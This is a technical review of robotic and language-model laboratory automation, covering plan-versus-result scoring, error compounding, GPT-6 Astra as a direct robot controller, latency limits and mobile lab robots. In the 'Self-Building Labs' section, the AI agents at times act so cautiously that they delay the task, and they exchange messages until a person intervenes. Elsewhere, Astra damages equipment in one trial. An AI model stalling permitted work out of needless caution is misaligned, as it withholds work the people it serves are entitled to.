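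### What a skilled operator's success shows

Teleoperation also tests the robot's hardware. If a person can rack a tube through the robot's own arm and gripper, these are strong and precise enough for the job. A policy that fails at it must be falling short in perception or control. Let $J_{\text{op}}$ be the operator's success rate, $J_\pi$ the policy's, and $J_{\text{max}}$ the best rate that any controller could achieve with that arm and gripper. The operator is one possible controller, so

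$$J_{\text{max}} \ge J_{\text{op}}$$

and better perception and control could improve the policy by at least $J_{\text{op}} - J_\pi$. For example, if the operator racks 98 of 100 tubes and the policy racks 90, at least 8 points of the shortfall don't come from the arm or gripper. The operator's rate has to include failed attempts. Training sets often leave these out, so 400 good recordings show that the hardware can do the task, but not how often.

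This inference doesn't extend to the robot's cameras. An operator standing beside the robot sees the bench with both eyes and can lean in, but the policy that Suzuki and colleagues trained received images only 224 pixels wide. If such an image covers 60 cm of bench, each pixel covers 2.7 mm, so a slight misalignment that is obvious to a person may be almost invisible to the policy. Cameras on the robot's wrists help, but some failures may still require a better camera rather than a better policy. To find out, an engineer could hide the bench from the operator and provide only the images the policy receives. If the operator still succeeds, the images contain enough information.

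An operator's failure is harder to interpret because, as Generalist points out, teleoperation suffers from delays, poor visibility and a lack of force feedback. A person who can't start a screw cap through a remote gripper might manage it easily if they could feel the thread, and a policy that reads a force sensor might too.

When a person completes a task with a hand-held gripper, that is weaker evidence that the robot hardware can do the task than when they complete it by controlling the robot. It shows that the gripper's shape suits the task, but not that the robot's arm has the necessary reach, strength and steadiness, because the person's arm supplied them.

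## Language-model plans and their physical execution in laboratories

Robots can learn skills such as racking or scrubbing a tube from demonstrations, and language models can now make many of the decisions about which skill to use next. A chemist types in a goal, the model writes out the steps, and software turns them into commands for pipetting machines, pumps and robot arms. A success rate for such a system means little unless it is clear which part of this process the evaluators scored.

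### Plans, commands and results

A written plan is correct if carrying out its steps would achieve the goal. Machine commands are valid if the equipment's software accepts and completes them. The physical result is right only if the intended amount of the right substance ends up in the right place and condition. Suppose a plan calls for 50 mL of water in a flask, and a pump accepts the command and turns the required number of times. If the tubing has come loose, the water ends up on the bench even though the pump's log shows a completed command.

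If a wrong plan never produces the right result by luck, then

$$P(\text{result}) = P(\text{plan}) \times P(\text{valid commands} \mid \text{plan}) \times P(\text{result} \mid \text{plan, valid commands})$$

If plans are correct 95% of the time and the other two stages succeed 97% and 70% of the time, the right result comes out 65% of the time, but checking only the plans would give a figure of 95%. Tests of chemical knowledge are an even less direct measure of laboratory performance. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which skill at answering questions did not reliably translate into laboratory competence.

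### How researchers scored three early systems

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, scored a kitchen robot's plans and results separately. Their system, SayCan, gave a language model a list of the robot's existing skills, such as finding a sponge or picking one up. The model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a second network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position. SayCan ran the skill with the highest product of the two estimates. For example, if no sponge is in view, picking one up might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, while finding one might score 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

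The model could choose only from existing skills, so its commands were always valid. A plan counted as correct if two of three raters agreed that the chosen skills would fulfil the instruction. The task counted as done if two of three raters who watched the robot agreed that it had succeeded. The last column below is the rate of completed tasks divided by the rate of correct plans.

| Test | Instructions | Correct plan | Task done | Correct plans carried out |
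|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the robot had trained | 101 | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| Real office kitchen | 101 | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| Real kitchen, explicitly worded instructions only | 15 | 93% | 47% | 50% |
| Tasks with a drawer | 21 | 100% | 33% | 33% |

After the move to the real kitchen, planning success fell by 3 percentage points and execution success by 14. Every plan for the drawer tasks was correct, but two-thirds of the attempts failed because the robot's drawer skills were poor.

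Ahn and colleagues also repeated the mock-kitchen test with a weaker language model. The rate of correct plans fell from 84% to 70%, and the rate of completed tasks fell from 74% to 61%. They emphasise that a better language model made a better robot. The robot carried out 88% of correct plans with the stronger model and 87% with the weaker one, so the improvement came from planning.

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that produced evidence at all three levels. To test its written plans, the team asked it for ways to make seven common compounds, including aspirin. They graded only the text of its answers, from 1 to 5, with anything below 3 a failure. With web search, Coscientist got full marks in every trial for four of the compounds.

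Boiko and colleagues then had Coscientist plan two standard reactions and program a liquid handler to run them. Its first program misnamed a command for the heating and shaking module. Coscientist looked the command up in the documentation and corrected the program, which then ran. Chemical analysis found the intended products of both reactions, but a person had moved the plates between machines, and the team gives no success rate over repeated runs.

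Valid commands can still go wrong. In one test, Coscientist wrote code for a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments that customers send in over the internet. The code ran successfully, but an air bubble went into the instrument along with the caffeine sample. A wrong command name produces an error message that a language model can act on, but the bubble showed up only in the measurements.

In *Organa*, Darvish, Skreta and colleagues (2024) judged their system mainly by its chemical results. In the longest experiment, a robot arm polished and washed an electrode and dipped it into a solution, while a pump moved the liquids. The system repeated this 19-action plan for six solutions of different acidity, for a total of 114 actions in about 130 minutes. Over three such experiments, the system's estimate of one chemical constant was 8.03. Chemists working by hand got 8.02, and the published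 value is 7.68.

The agreement with the chemists is good evidence that the equipment worked as intended. In a test of how much salt, sugar or alum would dissolve in water, the arm poured the water itself, and the results were off by 7% to 12%, mostly because of the pouring. The team reports no separate score for plans and completed too few runs to give a reliable success rate.

Organa also could not revise its movement plan during a run. *Labference* (2026), a simulated laboratory benchmark, illustrates why that matters with a centrifuge, which needs two equal tubes in opposite slots. With twelve slots, a tube in slot 1 needs its partner in slot 7. If the robot accidentally puts the first tube in slot 2, the partner belongs in slot 8, but a robot following the original plan would still put it in slot 7.

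*Labference* scores the choice of action and its execution separately. In its first test, the robot had to add one of four standard weights to a balance to reach a target. A GPT-driven system chose the right weight in all 10 simulated trials and completed the task in 8. The vision-language-action model π0.5, trained on 180 demonstrations, chose correctly in 10 of 50 trials and also completed the task in 8. Both therefore completed 80% of the trials in which they chose correctly, and the difference in their overall completion rates (80% and 16%) came from the choice of weight. The numbers are small and the trials were not matched, but the overall rates alone would not have shown this pattern.

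### The arithmetic of long procedures

As in the ten-step protocol described earlier, if each of $n$ independent stages succeeds with probability $p$, the whole procedure succeeds with probability $p^n$. A procedure with 19 stages, each 95% reliable, succeeds only 38% of the time. For it to succeed 90% of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 99.4% of the time.

Retries help a good deal. Suppose the system notices a share $d$ of its failures and tries the failed stage once more, with the same chance of success as before. Then

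$$P = \left[\,p + (1-p)\,d\,p\,\right]^n$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $d = 0.8$, each stage succeeds 98.8% of the time and all nineteen succeed about 80% of the time. Most of the remaining failures are undetected. These occur in 1% of attempts at a stage, while detected failures followed by a failed retry occur in 0.2%. Unlimited retries would therefore raise the overall success rate only to about 82%, while detecting 95% of failures would raise it to 91% with a single retry.

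Whether an 80% detection rate is realistic depends on the type of error. Organa's language model compared each measurement with the expected value. It caught seven of eight deliberately introduced errors, which is compatible with a true rate of about 53% to 98%, and raised three false alarms in 40 normal experiments. Visually detecting that a robot has mishandled something appears to be harder. In *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures in chemistry laboratories, four general-purpose vision-language models were tested on whether a failure had occurred, and they were correct in 47% to 60% of cases. These were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and larger current ones may do better. If a system detects only half of its failures, all nineteen stages succeed about 60% of the time.

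The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a bumped camera ruins 5% of runs from beginning to end and nothing else goes wrong. Each stage then succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole run. Multiplying the stage rates would therefore give far too low a figure. Retries wouldn't help, because the camera would still be in the wrong place.

Other dependencies between stages lower the success rate further. A plate that sits slightly crooked may pass one stage and cause the next to fail. Some failures, such as a spilled sample or a broken vial, make a retry impossible. With 80% of failures detected, the chance of completing all nineteen stages falls from 80% to 56% if retries work only half the time.

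The BioAgent robot from the previous section, which averaged about 97% success per step, provides a rough check on the formula. Assuming that the robot detects 80% of failures and that retries are independent, the formula predicts that its 20-step procedure would succeed about 87% of the time. Its actual success rate with recovery was only 66%, so it must have missed many failures or been unable to undo them.

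By the same arithmetic, if each of Organa's 114 steps had succeeded 95% of the time, the full experiment would have worked about three times in a thousand. The team completed it more than once, so the average step must have been much more reliable than that. Many of the steps were pump or measurement operations, which rarely fail, and a person corrected at least one problem after the system raised an alert.

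### A laboratory that builds its own procedures

*Self-Building Labs* (November 2026), whose digital twin and drawer trials came up earlier, describes the most ambitious recent system of this kind. To automate the work engineers do before an experiment can run, its developers gave GPT-6 Astra a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and access to the machines' software interfaces, and had it build whatever was missing.

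The agent first built the digital twin. It looked for existing 3D models of each machine and, where it found none, made approximate ones from manuals and photographs. It then moved a camera on the robot's wrist to several positions and adjusted the simulated layout until the rendered views matched the real ones. Each simulated machine accepted the same commands as the real one, so the agent could test a program in the twin and then send it to the real equipment by changing the address.

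In the main demonstration, the agent designed a set of mixtures to see which conditions made quantum dots grow. Quantum dots are crystals a few nanometres across that glow under ultraviolet light. The agent wrote a program for a liquid handler, ran it in the manufacturer's simulator, and checked that there was enough water and enough pipette tips. The control software then locked the program file against changes. During the run, the agent read the machine's state before sending each command and confirmed afterwards that the machine had stopped moving. The liquid handler acknowledged all 236 commands.

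A robot arm on a rail then handled the filled plate in 19 stages. It carried the plate to a sealing machine and then to an intermediate holder, where it released the plate and gripped it again by its short side. It then loaded the plate into an instrument that kept it at 60 °C and measured its glow for eight hours. The light from the brightest well grew stronger, which is consistent with quantum dots growing.

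This experiment therefore reached all three levels, with a plan, accepted commands and a measured result. But the measurement doesn't confirm every earlier step. The developers list the volumes the agent commanded for each well, and a modest pipetting error could have gone unnoticed.

### What transferred and what needed touch

Movements through free space and coarse positioning could often transfer directly from the digital twin to the real robot, but the agent had to work out grasping and insertion to within a millimetre on the real equipment, using a force sensor at the wrist.

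The procedure for putting a plate into a holder shows what the sensor added:

1. The arm lines the plate up using the wrist camera and lowers it.
2. If the sensor registers contact too high up, the plate is probably resting on the rim, and the arm stops.
3. The arm shifts the plate sideways in small steps until the load drops, then continues downward.
4. It opens the gripper only if both the height and the forces look right, and then checks the plate with the camera.

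The tightest fit was in the sample drawer of an HPLC, an instrument that separates and measures the components of a liquid. The plate had nominal clearances of about 0.4 mm on each side in one direction and 0.2 mm in the other. People had fitted two magnets to the front of the drawer for the gripper to hold while opening it. In physical trials, force readings showed that the magnets let go before the drawer was fully open. The agent then had the robot hook one finger behind the front panel and pull instead.

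The agent's most accurate predictions concerned liquids, but on different equipment. A platform in Amsterdam pumps small packets of liquid through narrow tubing, and the agent modelled when each packet would reach a sensor downstream. If the tubing between two sensors holds a volume $V$ and the pump delivers $Q$ per minute, the packet takes

$$t = \frac{V}{Q} = \frac{3.923\ \text{mL}}{0.78\ \text{mL/min}} \approx 5.03\ \text{min}$$

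or about 302 seconds. The agent estimated $V$ from 16 measured transits and then predicted 12 others that it had not used for the estimate. These took five to ten minutes, and every prediction was within 1.4 seconds, an error of less than 0.5%. The model also handled interruptions. When the pump paused for 45 seconds while a packet was leaving, the liquid took 94.5 seconds to pass the last sensor, compared with a prediction of 94.6.

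This accuracy doesn't carry over to pouring, because the pump displaces a set volume, like the piston in a pipetting machine. The agent also built a more detailed model that included gas pressure and flow resistance, but it was no more accurate. All the tests used one solvent with the reactor's lamp off. When the agent later ran reactions on the platform, one run failed during preparation and another produced a packet that had broken up.

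### Silent failures, human help and missing success rates

Some device failures in the project produced no error message, so the agent could not tell success from failure. If the available signals are the same in both cases, solving this problem requires another sensor rather than better reasoning. Examples include the force sensor for insertion and the optical sensors that detected liquid in the Amsterdam tubing.

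People also did much of the work. They prepared the stock solutions, pipetted them into the source plate by hand and approved the agent's plan. On the Amsterdam platform, an operator helped set a needle's depth because the camera images alone could not show it. The developers also saw the agent rely on assumptions it should have checked, and at other times act so cautiously that it delayed the task. When the project's several AI agents disagreed, they sometimes kept exchanging messages until a person stepped in.

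Several of the most striking demonstrations took place only in simulation, including a procedure that links two workstations with a mobile robot, a search through 10,000 arrangements of equipment in a glovebox, and a robot that takes a sample by elevator to an instrument on another floor. Two safety checks were also tested only in simulation. In one test, a robot finger pressed against a drawer for a second, and the force reached 7 newtons with the check and 20 without it.

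*Self-Building Labs* gives no success rates for the plate transfers, the sealing or the drawer, although the developers tested their procedures repeatedly. They name measuring performance over successive cycles as the next step. One completed run of 19 stages is weak evidence of reliability, because about one run in seven would finish without a failure even if each stage succeeded only 90% of the time. Better estimates have to come from robots that have repeated the same tasks for days or weeks in working laboratories.

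### Where the physical difficulty goes

In the quantum-dot experiment, a liquid handler measured the volumes, a sealing machine applied the film, and a plate reader did the heating and measuring, so the language model never had to control the flow of a liquid. These kinds of machines were dependable before language models existed. The arm carried a rigid plate of known size between them, and people had made that easier by adding custom holders at five of the places where it set plates down.

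The agent could make such parts itself. It designed a holder with three openings for a device that stirs and illuminates vials, and sent the design to a 3D printer. One robot arm then fitted the holder into the device with about 0.25 mm of clearance on each side, took a vial from a second arm and placed it in the holder. Because the holder kept the vial upright, the agent had replaced a handling problem with a design problem, and language models are better at design.

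The agent also turned each successful procedure into a fixed script of movements, sensor checks and recovery steps, because its cycle of looking, reasoning, writing code and moving was too slow for the chemistry. The script runs without the language model, which takes over again only when something happens that the script does not cover. *Labference* gives an idea of the time this can save, since its GPT-driven system needed about 30 minutes of computation and about 50 seconds of movement for each weighing. The simulator paused while the model was computing, but a real reaction would have continued.

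This way of working resembles ordinary laboratory automation, with the agent in the engineer's role. The agent can do parts of that job much faster. On the Amsterdam platform, it built the digital twin and a model of 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that language models are still subject to the engineering requirements of automated laboratories. The machines still need software interfaces that report their true state, and plates and vessels still need to be where the robot expects them.

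A script can also be relied on only under conditions like those in which the agent tested it. If someone moves the sealing machine or buys plates with a different rim, the agent has to check the script again on the real equipment and may have to repeat the physical trials. This work is easier to justify in a laboratory that runs the same procedure every day, because it uses each tested script many times. A laboratory that handles different glassware every week would need the agent, or a person, at almost every step, unless a language model can control the arm directly and quickly enough to do without scripts.

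## Language models that move the robot themselves

In autumn 2026, several research teams tested whether a general-purpose model could control a robot directly, without ready-made skills or tested scripts. They used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. Astra handled rigid objects on a table well, but it was bad at tight fits and very slow.

### From camera images to gripper movements

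Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, used a simple control loop for a two-armed robot:

1. Software sends the model the instruction, images from three cameras, the positions of both grippers and the joint angles.
2. The model replies with target values for the position, tilt or opening of either gripper, such as a height of 0.78 metres for the right one.
3. Ordinary software rejects targets that are out of range or unreachable, calculates the joint movements and runs them.
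4. The model receives new images and the distance by which the gripper missed its target, and the cycle repeats up to 100 times.

The language model replaces the policy, although nobody has trained it on this robot. It can correct itself between movements but can't react to anything that happens during one.

A model can also write code that moves the robot. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Astra wrote short programs that drove a wheeled two-armed robot and read its cameras. A program can move the robot and check its progress many times without calling the model.

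In a third arrangement, the language model supervises a faster learned controller. The robotics company Galbot tested this in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026). For tabletop tasks, the vision-language-action model π0.5 proposed a sequence of 50 small steps. Astra then either let the robot carry out the first few or replaced them with its own short correction. The Galbot team calls this hybrid control and uses the term direct control for setups in which Astra produces all the movements.

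### Scores in simulation

Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 2,100 times on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks, with the standard step limits and no demonstrations. It succeeded in 22.5% of runs, while the older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% with the same interface. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of runs but poured liquid into a cup in only 4% and never inserted tubes. The best trained policy inserted them in 59% of runs, so the task was possible in the simulator.

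Poor distance estimates probably explain some of these failures. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Astra estimate distances from ordinary colour images and the cameras' settings. Its average errors in three simulated examples were 1.9 to 3.8 cm. Errors that large would make a tube miss its slot in a rack.

Touch data helped Astra more as numbers than as images. On five simulated contact tasks, the model succeeded in 14% of trials with camera images alone, 30% when images from touch sensors were added, and 50% when the measured forces were added as text instead. A laboratory that connects a force sensor to a language model should therefore probably send the readings as text.

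The largest study, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026), reports the highest RoboDojo score, 81.9% for Astra. Before the test, the researchers let Astra study successful demonstrations of the tasks and write notes, reference movements and small programs that it could consult during each run. This is called in-context learning, because the model's weights stay the same. The researchers also allowed Astra up to ten times the normal number of steps.

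The extra steps mattered most, roughly tripling the success rate that Astra had reached with demonstrations and the normal step limit. In a separate comparison at the normal limit, demonstrations alone raised success from 15.6% to 29.7%.

But demonstrations don't always help. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one example from a different layout of the same task, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% if the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% if it was a written description. On five other simulated tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that showing only the first and last images of a demonstration lowered the success rate from 64% to 46%, while combining images, written steps and recorded movements raised it to 86%. The 81.9% on RoboDojo therefore depends on a good set of demonstrations as well as on allowing enough time.

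### Trials on real robots

The same team then ran Astra on eight real robot platforms, including single arms, two-armed robots, mobile robots and a humanoid. Astra had no demonstrations, and each trial normally had a 60-minute limit. The last column gives the range of true success rates compatible with each result.

| Real task | Successes | Compatible with |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 74% to 99% |
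| Folding cloth, on one arm | 2 of 4 | 15% to 85% |
| Inserting a plug, on three platforms | 0 of 11 | 0% to 26% |
| Navigating and searching, on one mobile robot | 9 of 23 | 22% to 59% |

Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern on another two-armed robot. Without a demonstration, Astra put a block in a bowl in all five trials, but put one into a close-fitting cup in only two of five. It failed every time to grasp a mango, which was too long for the gripper to hold lengthwise and had a peach beside it.

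Zhang and colleagues got worse results and halted their trials after Astra damaged equipment. Of the 33 trials they kept, one fully succeeded, with the robot stacking bowls. All three attempts to insert tubes failed. The team selected these trials to diagnose problems, so the results don't give a reliable success rate.

### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

The sim-to-real gap, $\Delta(\pi)$, compares one policy on the same task in both settings, so it can't be calculated from Astra's 81.9% in simulation and 0 of 11 plugs on hardware. The tasks were different, and so in effect was the policy, because Astra had demonstrations and extra steps only in simulation. A program scored the simulated runs, and a person judged the real ones. On some platforms, a person had also written advice for Astra about where to grasp.

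Zhang and colleagues had Astra try to plug in a simulated charger 50 times without demonstrations, and it never earned even partial credit. Because it failed a similar task in simulation under similar conditions, its failures on real plugs are not evidence of a performance gap between simulation and reality. For rigid pick-and-place, the Joint Research Team reports that real results match simulated ones. The main evidence for a gap is that the 81.9% depended on conditions that real robots don't offer.

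### What real robots did not allow

Retries cost nothing in simulation except computation. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, ends the run for good with probability $h$, and otherwise leaves the robot free to try again. After up to $n$ attempts, the chance of success is

$$P_n = \frac{q}{q+h}\left[1-(1-q-h)^n\right]$$

If each attempt has a 15% chance of success ($q = 0.15$) and failures do no harm ($h = 0$), the robot succeeds within ten attempts 80% of the time. If one attempt in ten breaks the vial or stops the robot ($h = 0.10$), that falls to 57%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 60%.

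Some failures could not be undone in simulation either. In one run, a cup tipped over and spilled its liquid, and the run failed with most of its steps unused. On hardware, a run can end in other ways as well.

One of these is the protective stop, which halts an arm when it meets more force than its controller allows. A gripper triggered one when it touched the table while folding thin cloth. On one arm, two of three plug-insertion trials ended in a collision fault. Astra could not restart the robot after such faults. A simulated arm without these limits could have pressed on the table and tried again.

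Repeated attempts also heat the motors. On one robot hand, finger joints stalled under load and heated up to 62 °C, a limit Astra had set for itself, and the attempt stopped. A mobile robot's torso overheated in both of its flower-collecting runs. Astra had no direct reading of the load its commands put on the joints, so it could not easily tell when it was straining them.

Robots performed better on real hardware when given an example or written instructions. When Zhou and colleagues gave Astra one example of a similar task, its successes rose from 10 of 25 to 20 of 25. It grasped the mango in three of five trials instead of none, and fitted the block into the cup in four instead of two. In the larger study, a robot hand failed all three attempts to grasp an object, then succeeded in all three after a person wrote grasping instructions for it. In a laboratory, someone would have to record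 such examples for new glassware, so a general model doesn't entirely remove the need to teach the robot.

Success also depended on what the cameras showed. In a task that involved putting a flower in a vase, one arm held the stem from above, where its wrist camera had no view of the vase's mouth, and the flower fell beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its wrist camera showed the mouth, then completed the task. A gripper holding a pipette above a vial can block the view in the same way, so a second arm or a fixed side camera may help more than better instructions.

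### Simulators that wait for an answer

Most simulators pause while the model computes. RoboDojo's normal step limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot motion, depending on the task. Under these limits, Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation, roughly 40 to 400 times as long. With the extended limit, an average run took more than three hours. Unlike a block on a table, many things in a laboratory won't stay where they are for that long.

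The Galbot team measured how long Astra took to make single decisions in a simulated walking test, where it produced detailed body movements for a humanoid. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. The trained planner that Astra replaced took about 0.08 seconds per plan. Astra failed to reach the goal in all five attempts even though the simulator was paused during every call, so a faster version of the same model would still have failed.

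Real robots showed the same delays. On the humanoid in the larger study, Astra spent about 90% of each run computing, and a manipulation trial took over an hour. Zhou and colleagues report that their real tasks took up to about 20 minutes. They also report that RoboDojo runs averaged 28 minutes, more than ten times as long as a family of trained policies needed.

The Joint Research Team built a simulated apartment that keeps running while Astra decides what to do. In one run, Astra watched an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, but the burner was not off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. In another run, Astra kept pushing a tap that it needed to turn, and the sink overflowed.

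Many chemical reactions continue while a robot waits for a language model to respond. In a reaction with a half-life of five minutes, about 9% of the remaining starting material reacts during a single 40-second model call. If a benchmark pauses the reaction during the call, its score leaves out the error caused by this delay, however accurately it simulates the chemistry.

### Making fewer slow decisions

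A learned controller can take over much of the movement, but it doesn't necessarily save much time. On ten RoboDojo tasks, hybrid control succeeded in 24 of 50 runs and direct control in 13. In the hybrid runs, the learned controller, π0.5, supplied 86% of the steps, but Astra still had to review each proposal. Hybrid control used 55% as many tokens (the pieces of text and image that providers charge for) as direct control. At the larger study's rough rate of one dollar per million tokens, an attempt would cost about $12 with hybrid control and $23 with direct control.

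The learned controller has to suit the task. On ten other simulated tasks, mostly simple pick-and-place, direct control succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and hybrid control in 46. π0.5 alone succeeded in only 18, so under hybrid control Astra was often correcting its poor suggestions.

Success also depends on how often the model checks the controller. In the larger study, π0.5 succeeded in about 6% of RoboDojo runs when Astra gave it goals and let it carry them out unchecked. When Astra reviewed every proposed action, success rose to 24%. Reviewing four actions at a time gave 26% and used about a third as many tokens. These tests used the normal step limit and no demonstrations.

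Experience from simulation can also reduce the number of decisions. He et al. asked Astra to drive a real robot to an elevator panel and touch a button. In some trials, Astra received the images, commands and joint positions from one successful simulated run. In others, it received the simulator's files describing the robot's shape and cameras.

| Material supplied to Astra | Mean time on the real robot | Range over three trials |
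|---|---|---|
| Basic controls only | 740 s | 432 to 980 s |
| Record of a simulated success | 371 s | 364 to 381 s |
| Simulator's description of the robot | 348 s | 284 to 409 s |

Simulated experience about halved the time, even though the real lobby and button differed from the simulated ones. The record gave Astra a working arm position, which it could then adjust using the real camera images. The record also led to a mistake in two trials, where the robot first moved left, which would have suited the simulated lobby, and then had to come back. The test was fairly lenient, since an operator counted any contact between the gripper's tip and the button as a success, even if the button didn't go down.

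During the simulated trials, Astra also wrote a short program that moved the robot forward and checked for the button's light, repeating both steps until the light came on. Running the steps this way saves an estimated 15 to 25 seconds for each call to the model it avoids. When He and colleagues turned the program into reusable routines, the final approach took about 30% less time in simulation. Like the fixed scripts in the quantum-dot experiment, such a routine is fast only while conditions stay as expected. In one trial, the robot was badly aligned and the routine had to call Astra seven times for a new direction.

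Written procedures can also transfer from simulation. *RoboBridge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to direct a learned policy. The language model wrote procedures in simulation, tested changes to them and kept the changes that worked. On three real tasks, such as putting a cake in a pot and covering it, the robot succeeded in 9 of 45 trials without these procedures and 23 of 45 with them. After ten real practice runs per task, during which the model revised the procedures, the robot succeeded in 44 of 45. GPT-5.5 had almost no success moving a robot directly on RoboDojo, so a model that is poor at direct control can still be useful for directing a good controller.

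### Bench tasks that can wait

Let $r$ be the rate at which something changes and $e$ the largest error a chemist can accept. The delay $\tau$ between a camera image and the action based on it must then satisfy

$$\tau \le \frac{e}{r}$$

The table applies this to some illustrative cases. The last row uses the equivalent formula for constant acceleration, with the slipping vial from earlier.

| Task | Change during the delay | Acceptable error | Longest delay |
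|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a capped vial between racks | None | Any | No limit |
| Working with an open dish | Loses 1 mL per hour | 0.1 mL | 6 minutes |
| Stopping a hotplate by hand | Warms by 5 °C per minute | 2 °C | 24 seconds |
| Stopping a pump by hand | Delivers 1 mL per second | 5 mL | 5 seconds |
| Ending a pour | Delivers 20 mL per second | 5 mL | 0.25 seconds |
| Catching a slipping vial | Accelerates at 1.5 m/s² | 1 cm | 0.1 seconds |

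With 15 to 40 seconds between decisions, a model like Astra can move capped vials, load a plate into an idle instrument or arrange equipment before an experiment. It is too slow to stop a pour or catch a vial, and the hotplate is a borderline case. The open dish loses an acceptable amount during one decision, but over a 20-minute task it would lose 0.33 mL, more than three times the limit. Frozen samples may also thaw during a task, even if no single decision takes long.

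Thermostats and metering pumps remove some of these deadlines because the model only has to choose their set values. A titration can also be paused between doses if a pump adds one small dose at a time and the pH stays steady during the pause.

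## What mobile and dual-arm robots have done in working laboratories

Robot arms were running chemistry experiments for days at a time well before language models could direct them. They repeated a small set of movements between known positions, in laboratories that people had adapted for the robots.

### Eight days in Liverpool

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm on a wheeled base at the University of Liverpool that searched for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light. The robot completed 688 experiments in eight days, working for 172 of the 192 hours, according to LabOnline's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*.

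The robot carried glass vials in racks of 16 between stations where machines added powder and liquid, capped the vials, mixed and illuminated the contents, and measured the hydrogen. A search algorithm used the results to choose the next batch. The arm mostly loaded and unloaded the machines. It made 4,816 single-vial transfers, or seven per experiment.

The base navigated with a laser-scanned map and stopped within 10 mm of its target position and 0.5° of its target orientation. This was not precise enough to place vials reliably, which required better than 0.5 mm.

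Burger and colleagues solved this with touch. They fixed a black cube beside each station, and the arm pressed on it six times before starting work. Three touches on the top gave the cube's height and its tilt in two directions. Two on one side gave the distance to that side and the cube's rotation, and one on an adjacent side gave the last coordinate. In 100 tests that started up to 15 mm and 2.5° off, this located the cube to within 0.12 mm. The arm could then use positions stored relative to the cube instead of finding each vial by camera.

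The team also designed a metal gripper with indents that fitted the vials and powder cartridges. Its fingers could expand to lock into matching recesses in the racks. The team reports that the gripper had never failed to grasp anything in operation, so the software checked only for failures in placing objects.

People supplied the vials, chemicals and racks, and the software texted them when vials ran low. The storage stations held 39 racks, but 688 experiments fill 43 racks, so someone probably restocked or emptied the stations during the eight days.

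### Later robots from the same group

Andrew Cooper, who leads the Liverpool group, told Chemistry World that adding an instrument to a hard-wired automated system can take a year. A robot on wheels can reach a new instrument anywhere in the room, but the group's next systems still took a long time to build.

*Modular, Multi-Robot Integration of Laboratories* (Lunt, Fakhruldeen and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated way to prepare crystals for X-ray diffraction, which identifies a solid from how it scatters X-rays. A wheeled robot carried racks of eight vials, and a two-armed robot prepared the samples. The crystals often grew large and stuck to the glass, so a magnetic stirring bar first broke them up. The two-armed robot then turned the vials upside down and put them on a shaker. The shaking threw the powder onto a sticky film inside each cap, so no robot had to scoop it. Finally,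 the two-armed robot unscrewed the caps and set them in a plate for the X-ray instrument.

Engineers taught the two-armed robot by guiding its arms through the movements, and they saved the wheeled robot's positions as coordinates. Processing a rack took about nine hours, eight of them for the X-ray scans. The team tested two compounds and got data at least as good as those from hand-prepared samples, though people mixed the solutions for one of the compounds. The published videos show a single rack, and Lunt and colleagues left round-the-clock operation for future work. Darvish and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, report that the system took three years to build, entirely in the laboratory and without simulation.

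In *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024), wheeled robots carried samples from an automated synthesis machine to two analytical instruments. Software decided which reactions to take further, using rules written by chemists. One run lasted almost four days. In another, which lasted three days, the system tried 18 combinations of ingredients, repeated the two promising ones six times each, and tested whether the products could trap other molecules.

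The robots made no positioning or placement errors in any of these experiments, and during the longer run people only restocked chemicals and consumables. Dai and colleagues had needed more than a year of development and debugging to make the system stable enough. They conclude that each module needs a very low failure rate.

### Cell culture and inorganic powders

The longest run with a detailed published record was in cell culture. Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine*, used a humanoid laboratory robot called Maholo LabDroid to turn stem cells into the pigmented cells that support the retina. They programmed it to seed cells, change their medium and move them to new plates. Over 185 days, the project ran 216 cultures of 40 days each, up to 48 at a time. The robot worked for 995 hours, or about 5.4 hours a day on average.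 It was idle most of the time while the cells grew, and on some days people did all the work.

The robot's first full run had no operating errors, but the cells did not develop well enough. Kanda and colleagues suggest that the written procedure left out physical details that people supply without recording them. An optimization program then tested 143 combinations of settings in 111 days, including how hard the robot squirted liquid to detach the cells. In a final check, pigmented cells covered 81% of the well under the best settings and 43% under the original ones. The robot's precise repetition helped because the program could vary one physical setting while the robot kept the others steady.

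*ReBiA* describes a robot that grows layers of tissue inside a purpose-built work area, after a technician passes in the starting cultures through a port. *Intelligent Systems for Inorganic Nanomaterial Synthesis* reports that a two-armed robot made silica particles about 200 nanometres across by following preset steps.

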